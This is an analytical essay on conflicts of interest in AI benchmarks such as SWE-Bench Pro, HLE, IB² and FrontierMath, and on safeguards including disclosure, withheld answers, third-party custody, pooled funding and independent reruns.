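Scale AI's leaderboard for the original SWE-Bench Pro includes rankings for Meta's recent models, which were missing for HLE. Muse Spark 1.1 is first with 61.5%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is second with 59.1%, and the earlier Muse Spark is third with 55.0%. Scale AI does not mention on the page that Meta owns nearly half of the company.

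The result looks worse than it is. The margins of error are over three points, and the three models would all tie for first place under the leaderboard's ranking rule. The top five models ran with the same software, so the software gave Meta's model no obvious advantage. Scale AI also lists Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 24th out of 25.

The choice of competitors is more questionable. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models on the list are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, although both companies had released stronger ones by June 2026. Scale AI may have been slow to update the page, but readers can't tell whether Meta's Muse Spark would still be first against its current rivals. Muse Spark is also not among the eleven systems in the paper on the revised test.

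Outsiders can at least run the public tasks themselves. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Scale AI's partner on HLE, does this, and it checked its setup by reproducing OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A similar run of Muse Spark 1.1 would show whether Scale AI's score for it is right.

### A seller that declares its conflict

Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, was much more open about its interests. *IB²*, by three of its employees (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, September 2026), ranks eleven systems on 128 office tasks, such as finding figures in spreadsheets and querying a database. Several of the systems come from Iterate.ai's competitors.

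The paper discloses that Iterate.ai designed the tasks, wrote the answers and paid the $245.99 it cost to run the models. No vendor provided free or early access. The paper also discloses that the vendors were neither told about the test nor offered a chance to reply. The ranking excludes Iterate.ai's own products, but the paper says the conflict "cannot be mitigated by design". The company had built the test to check those products before release, so the tasks may suit systems that resemble them. Excluding the products also means they can't rank below a competitor's.

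A tester can change a model's score by choosing where to run it. Stenstrom and colleagues ran the same model through three hosting companies and got scores of 26.12, 62.25 and 68.27. The first host accepted only four images at a time, although some tasks needed 13, and the second cut off long answers. They treat this as a reason to name the host along with the model. A less scrupulous seller could choose a poor host for a competitor's model.

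Readers can't check the scores because the tasks and answers are private. Stenstrom and colleagues also acknowledge this, and say that Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards disclose more than they do themselves. Outsiders can learn far more about the faults of SWE-Bench Pro than about those of IB², even though SWE-Bench Pro's latest paper declares no interests and the IB² paper declares them at length.

### How common are these ties?

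Mercor, which sells experts' work to labs, made a benchmark called APEX. OpenAI made GDPval, in which human experts grade work from 44 occupations, according to Stenstrom and colleagues. Expert grading leaves more room for personal taste than a software test does.

A handful of examples isn't enough to estimate what share of benchmarks have such ties, or how many of their makers disclose them. These examples are also unrepresentative, because people are more likely to investigate a famous test or one that has gone wrong. A fair estimate would need a broad sample of benchmarks, with the makers, funders and declared interests of each. Two existing comparisons don't record who paid for the work. Stenstrom and colleagues compare 18 earlier benchmarks and evaluation projects by features such as whether the tasks are public, and Wohnig and colleagues compare several testing platforms by features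 such as transparency and quality control.

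## Which safeguards reduce these conflicts?

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Bansal and Maini want companies that evaluate models privately to publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring their potential conflicts. They illustrate the need with a screenshot that shows OpenAI and Cohere as customers of Scale AI, which also ranked both companies' models. These customer relationships were public, but readers had to connect them to the rankings themselves.

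Bansal and Maini don't specify what the statement should contain. For HLE, a useful one would name the ranked labs that buy from Scale AI and give their approximate share of its revenue. It would also mention Meta's 49% stake and the Meta executive who chairs the board, and list who can see the private questions. Labs might object to the revenue figures because rivals could learn something from their data purchases, but a range such as 10–20% would reveal very little. Writing the statement would take a day or two, and most of it could also have gone into the declaration in *Nature*.

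Disclosing a conflict leaves the incentive in place, and readers still don't know how much to discount a score. Iterate.ai disclosed its conflict at length, but outsiders can't check its ranking. Disclosure helps most when readers can follow it up, for instance by rerunning the test or asking who approved a correction.

### Epoch AI's promise and its record

In January 2025, after criticism over OpenAI's hidden role in FrontierMath, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors and the public about sponsors and data access "from the outset". It has since released three more sets of problems, so outsiders can check whether it has kept this promise. Scale AI, the Center for AI Safety and OpenAI don't appear to have made a comparable promise about their benchmarks.

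Epoch AI has largely kept the promise for Tier 4. It announced in the same January statement that OpenAI had commissioned the harder problems, which were still unfinished, and a notice to possible contributors mentioned OpenAI's access. When Epoch AI reported GPT-5 Pro's record score later that year, it disclosed in the same post OpenAI's funding and the number of private problems and solutions the company had. It did the same for GPT-5.4. In December 2024, by contrast, readers who looked up the source of o3's score learned only that OpenAI had given "support".

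The remaining gaps mostly concern money. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the size of nearly every donation of $70,000 or more, but not what companies pay Epoch AI for its work, so readers can't tell how much of its income comes from OpenAI. The page also lists a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit" under OpenAI. If this was the review that led to the June 2026 corrections, OpenAI had a part in changing the answers to a benchmark used to test its own models, and perhaps paid for the work. On its Tier 4 page, Epoch AI mentions OpenAI's funding and exclusive access next to the correction notice and links to a fuller statement, but the notice doesn't mention the audit.

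xAI and Google DeepMind are customers too. Epoch AI (2026) reports in its review of 2025 that they commissioned evaluations of the mathematical abilities of Grok 4 and Gemini Deep Think. The post about GPT-5 Pro compared it with systems from both labs but disclosed only the tie to OpenAI. The post's summary stated that xAI's Grok 4 Heavy "lags", so being a customer evidently didn't protect xAI from an unflattering result.

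Epoch AI also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. The page doesn't list the companies or the amounts. A benchmark result that excited investors could in theory raise the value of those shares, though one score would rarely move them much.

The disclosure for FrontierMath Erdős, released on 1 September 2026, is less detailed. The benchmark consists of 68 unsolved conjectures linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. Epoch AI published the conjectures and the test code. Nobody knew the answers, so no lab could have them, and the part of the promise about data access hardly matters here.

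To test models on FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI gave each of five models up to $300 per conjecture, then made further attempts with a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All the attempts with Astra together used over $220,000 of computing. Neither Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) nor the accompanying paper, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, names anyone who paid for the attempts. The benchmark's own page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), has no funding notice like the one for Tier 4.

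There may have been no sponsor to disclose. In July 2026 the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch AI $600,000 as a "compute budget", which would have covered the bill. But OpenAI may have provided its unreleased model for free. That would have been a large in-kind gift from a contestant, and the promise should cover such gifts. Epoch AI could settle the question with a brief statement.

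Epoch AI's handling of Astra's score is more reassuring. Epoch AI had to guess the model's prices, and the real ones were about twice as high, so Astra had worked with a larger budget than its rivals. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed a $405 solution, which cut Astra's score from three conjectures to two. An evaluator that wanted to please OpenAI had an easy excuse to keep the third. On the other hand, only Astra received the extra attempts, which brought its total to five solved conjectures. Epoch AI stated repeatedly that these attempts didn't count towards the score, and Astra was the obvious candidate for them because the other four models had solved nothing.

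| Benchmark | Sponsor or buyer disclosed | Labs' access disclosed | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 4 | OpenAI | Yes, with numbers until the 2026 corrections | Price, contract, OpenAI's part in the corrections |
| Open Problems | Schmidt Sciences for the pilot; OpenAI bought access to the checking programs | Yes, for sale to anyone | Price |
| Erdős | None | Conjectures and code are public | Who paid for the computing |

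### Withholding the answers and writing down the ban

If Epoch AI had withheld every FrontierMath solution from OpenAI, OpenAI could not have accidentally trained on the solutions or studied the mathematicians' arguments. It would also have needed Epoch AI to grade its results, and it would have had no more access to the solutions than rival labs had.

Romer objected that even if a lab doesn't have the answers, a determined one could still pay mathematicians to solve the problems. The evaluator can prevent this by withholding the problem text too, as Epoch AI did for 20 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. Keeping answers from labs also doesn't help when a data vendor holds them, as Scale AI does for the private set of Humanity's Last Exam.

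The main drawback is that a lab would have to wait for scores on each version of a model. An automatic scoring service could shorten the wait, and a limit on submissions would reduce how much labs can inflate their results by reporting only the best of many versions.

When a lab holds a benchmark's questions or answers, a written ban on misusing them is useful. Unlike OpenAI's verbal promise about FrontierMath, a contract could name the people with access and require them to log each use. It could also ban uses the promise left out, such as choosing among versions of a model.

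An honest lab loses almost nothing if it can't train on the benchmark, but it loses more if it can't use the benchmark for tuning, because choosing between versions is one of the main reasons a lab wants a hard test. A compromise would be to split the problems in two. The lab could use one half however it liked, while the evaluator scored the finished model on the other half and published only that result. The benchmark would then need about twice as many problems for the same precision.

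### Giving the questions to a third party

A university, public institute or other organisation that neither sells data nor builds models could also hold the private benchmark questions. This would prevent a vendor's sales staff, or a former chief executive who now works for a lab, from seeing them.

*Benchmarking is Broken* goes further. Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a testing system run by a network of reviewers from different organisations, and compare it to a supervised school exam. It would work roughly as follows:

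- Reviewers write secret questions and publish a hash of the questions and answers before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code.
- Models take the test in a sealed computing environment, which is the same for all of them and logs everything they receive and produce.
- After the test, the organisers reveal a random selection of questions so that other reviewers can check their quality and confirm that they match the hash.
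- In each round, the organisers retire a fixed share of the questions and replace them.

Reviewers gain or lose reputation based on the quality of their work, and proven leaks lead to disqualification. Any team could enter a model if it covered the computing costs.

The hash would address a weakness of HLE and FrontierMath, because organisers could no longer change an answer unnoticed after seeing which models it helped. It wouldn't show whether somebody had given a lab the file beforehand. The sealed environment is harder to achieve because a lab that keeps its model's weights secret is unlikely to hand them over. If the model stays on the lab's computers, the questions have to be sent there and will stay there too.

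Replacing questions limits the damage from such leaks, but it costs money. If a benchmark of 300 problems replaced 30 in each round, the new problems would cost $9,000 at the lowest bonus in the advertisement that appears to be for FrontierMath, or $150,000 at HLE's top prize, before review. Expert reviewers are also hard to find. A reputation system works best when many people can judge a question, but few can judge a research-level problem, and some of them may already work for labs or data vendors.

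Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, as it did with FrontierMath, and a stricter custodian would let even fewer people check the questions. Publishing retired questions would help people find errors, but only after those errors had affected some scores.

Wohnig and colleagues present PeerBench as a supplement to open benchmarks and discuss its limits. They are less careful when they cite credit-rating agencies such as Moody's as an example of credible oversight. Bond issuers usually pay for their own ratings, so these agencies have much the same conflict as an evaluator paid by labs.

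### Separating sales from evaluation

Banks have to keep some departments apart so that, for example, an analyst who rates a company's shares doesn't answer to colleagues who want its business. Bansal and Maini suggest a similar separation for companies that both sell training data and evaluate models. At Scale AI, this would mean sales staff couldn't see private questions or influence which models the company tests, and people who write training data for labs wouldn't review exam questions.

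A wall between a vendor's benchmark work and its data business reduces pressure on individual employees and stops knowledge of the test from reaching customers, but the two sides would still share an owner and a board. Scale AI would also lose much of its advantage as a benchmark maker, since its reviewers came from its Outlier platform. It could still draw on Outlier by using different people for each job and keeping the two groups apart for about a year.

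Small organisations would find it harder to separate the staff who negotiate with a lab from those who evaluate its model. Epoch AI had 21 full-time staff at the end of 2025 and took on 13 commissioned projects and consultations that year. The same few people may have to do both jobs.

Epoch AI instead relies on rules about which work to accept. Before it takes a client, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes, whether the work will be public, and whether the price is at least what an industry consultant would charge. The price rule is sensible because a cheap evaluation would be a favour to the lab, but Epoch AI uses the profits to subsidise its public research, which gives it a reason to keep its clients happy. It also prefers partners that make important decisions about AI, which include the largest labs. Epoch AI set these rules itself, and no outside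 body appears to enforce them.

### Repeating the test

Independently rerunning a benchmark catches invented scores and unusually generous settings. Epoch AI's test of the released o3, for example, showed how the version available to customers performed. Reruns are much less useful against biased question selection or a wrong answer key, because a second evaluator using the same questions will reproduce the errors. A model that has memorised the answers will also score just as well on a rerun.

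Independent checks are easiest when the test is public. Anyone can download FrontierMath Erdős and rerun it for up to $20,400 per model (68 conjectures at $300 each). Checking a claimed solution costs far less. A free program called Comparator confirms that a proof establishes exactly the stated conjecture and doesn't assume the result, so readers don't have to trust the lab that found the proof or the evaluator that reported it.

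Google DeepMind maintains the library from which Epoch AI took 50 of the 68 formal statements. Anyone who knows Lean can read the statements and raise objections, which makes the involvement of a lab being tested less worrying than it would be on a secret benchmark.

This approach suits only some subjects. Most of HLE's questions have no formal proof, and even in mathematics a model may find an argument that it can't translate into Lean within the budget. The public conjectures also become less useful once solved. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI can leave out conjectures solved before a later model's training data ends, but this makes the test smaller.

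### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence that changing who pays can improve reporting comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India. Certain plants there had to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client.

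The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system in which each plant was randomly assigned an auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they were making them up. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

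The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the new system worked, but Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't separate the effects of the central pool, the repeat measurements and the random choice of auditor. A benchmark fund that copied only the central pool might achieve much less.

The closest parallel in AI is a lab that commissions an evaluation of its own model, as xAI did with Grok 4. The lab chooses the evaluator, pays it and may or may not come back. For the benchmarks themselves, the comparison breaks down in several places:

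- Gujarat's regulator could require plants to accept an assigned auditor. No authority has that power over labs and benchmark makers.
- Many firms could measure a chimney's emissions. Very few organisations can produce research-level mathematics problems, so there would be hardly anyone to assign at random.
- Emissions have a true value that a second team can measure. Someone can repeat a benchmark score in the same way, but no instrument can measure whether the organisers chose fair questions.
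- Every plant wanted a low reading. A data vendor may want low scores at first and higher ones later, and a lab mainly wants to beat its rivals.

Most of Gujarat's old audits were unreliable, whereas nobody has shown that Scale AI or Epoch AI falsified a score, so a similar reform of AI benchmarking would have less to correct.

A pooled fund for benchmarks could collect money from several labs, foundations and governments, and an independent board would choose who builds the benchmarks. No contributor would own the questions or receive the answers. A benchmark maker would not lose all its funding when one lab withdraws, but the fund would not remove interests that all the labs share, such as a preference for tests on which scores rise quickly.

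### Matching safeguards to risks

| Safeguard | Risks it reduces | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of funding, sales and access | Hidden conflicts; misinformed contributors | The incentive itself | Some commercial secrecy |
| Answers withheld from every lab | Privileged access; accidental training on answers | Labs that solve the questions themselves; leaks by the organisers | Slower testing; less value to a sponsor |
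| Written ban on training and tuning | Misunderstandings; careless use | Deliberate breaches, which are hard to detect | Little for training, more for tuning |
| Third-party custody | Access by a vendor's staff or owner | Leaks during testing; undetected errors | Staff, security and new questions |
| Pooled funding | Dependence on one lab | Interests that all the labs share | Coordination; labs that benefit without paying |
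| Wall between sales and evaluation | Pressure on evaluators; test knowledge reaching customers | A shared owner and board | Duplicate staff |
| Independent reruns | Invented scores; generous settings | Biased questions; memorised answers | Computing; access to private questions |

### Would strict rules leave hard benchmarks unfunded?

One objection is that labs pay for hard benchmarks because they get something their rivals don't. If Epoch AI had refused to give OpenAI the solutions, OpenAI might have paid less or hired its own mathematicians, and the public would have had no FrontierMath scores.

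This is a serious objection to some of the safeguards, but not all. Disclosure and a written ban on training would have burdened OpenAI very little. A lab's reasons for refusing a deal over either requirement would be worth knowing.

Withholding answers is the safeguard that might actually reduce funding, but Epoch AI has since found other ways to pay for difficult problems. The foundation Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot of Epoch AI's Open Problems collection. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the main expense is paying mathematicians, and sales of access to the checking programs help cover it. OpenAI, the only buyer when the collection came out in July 2026, was evidently willing to pay without owning the benchmark. But the other labs were content to let it pay alone, which is a bad sign for a pooled fund that relies on labs.

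Foundations could cover much of the funding gap. Epoch AI raised $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025 and spent $5 million. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving granted it another $22.7 million. That is about 110 times the $207,000 that would have covered one senior mathematician and the lowest bonus for 300 problems. FrontierMath's full cost was certainly higher, but a grant of this size could pay for several such benchmarks. Epoch AI was in a weaker position in 2024, when its largest listed grant was $4.1 million and also had to support all its other research.

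Foundation funding also creates dependence. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 96% of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. This is a much smaller problem than OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, because a foundation has no model on the leaderboard. But if Coefficient Giving stopped donating, Epoch AI would probably have to turn to the labs again, and it would negotiate better terms if it had already decided which terms to refuse.
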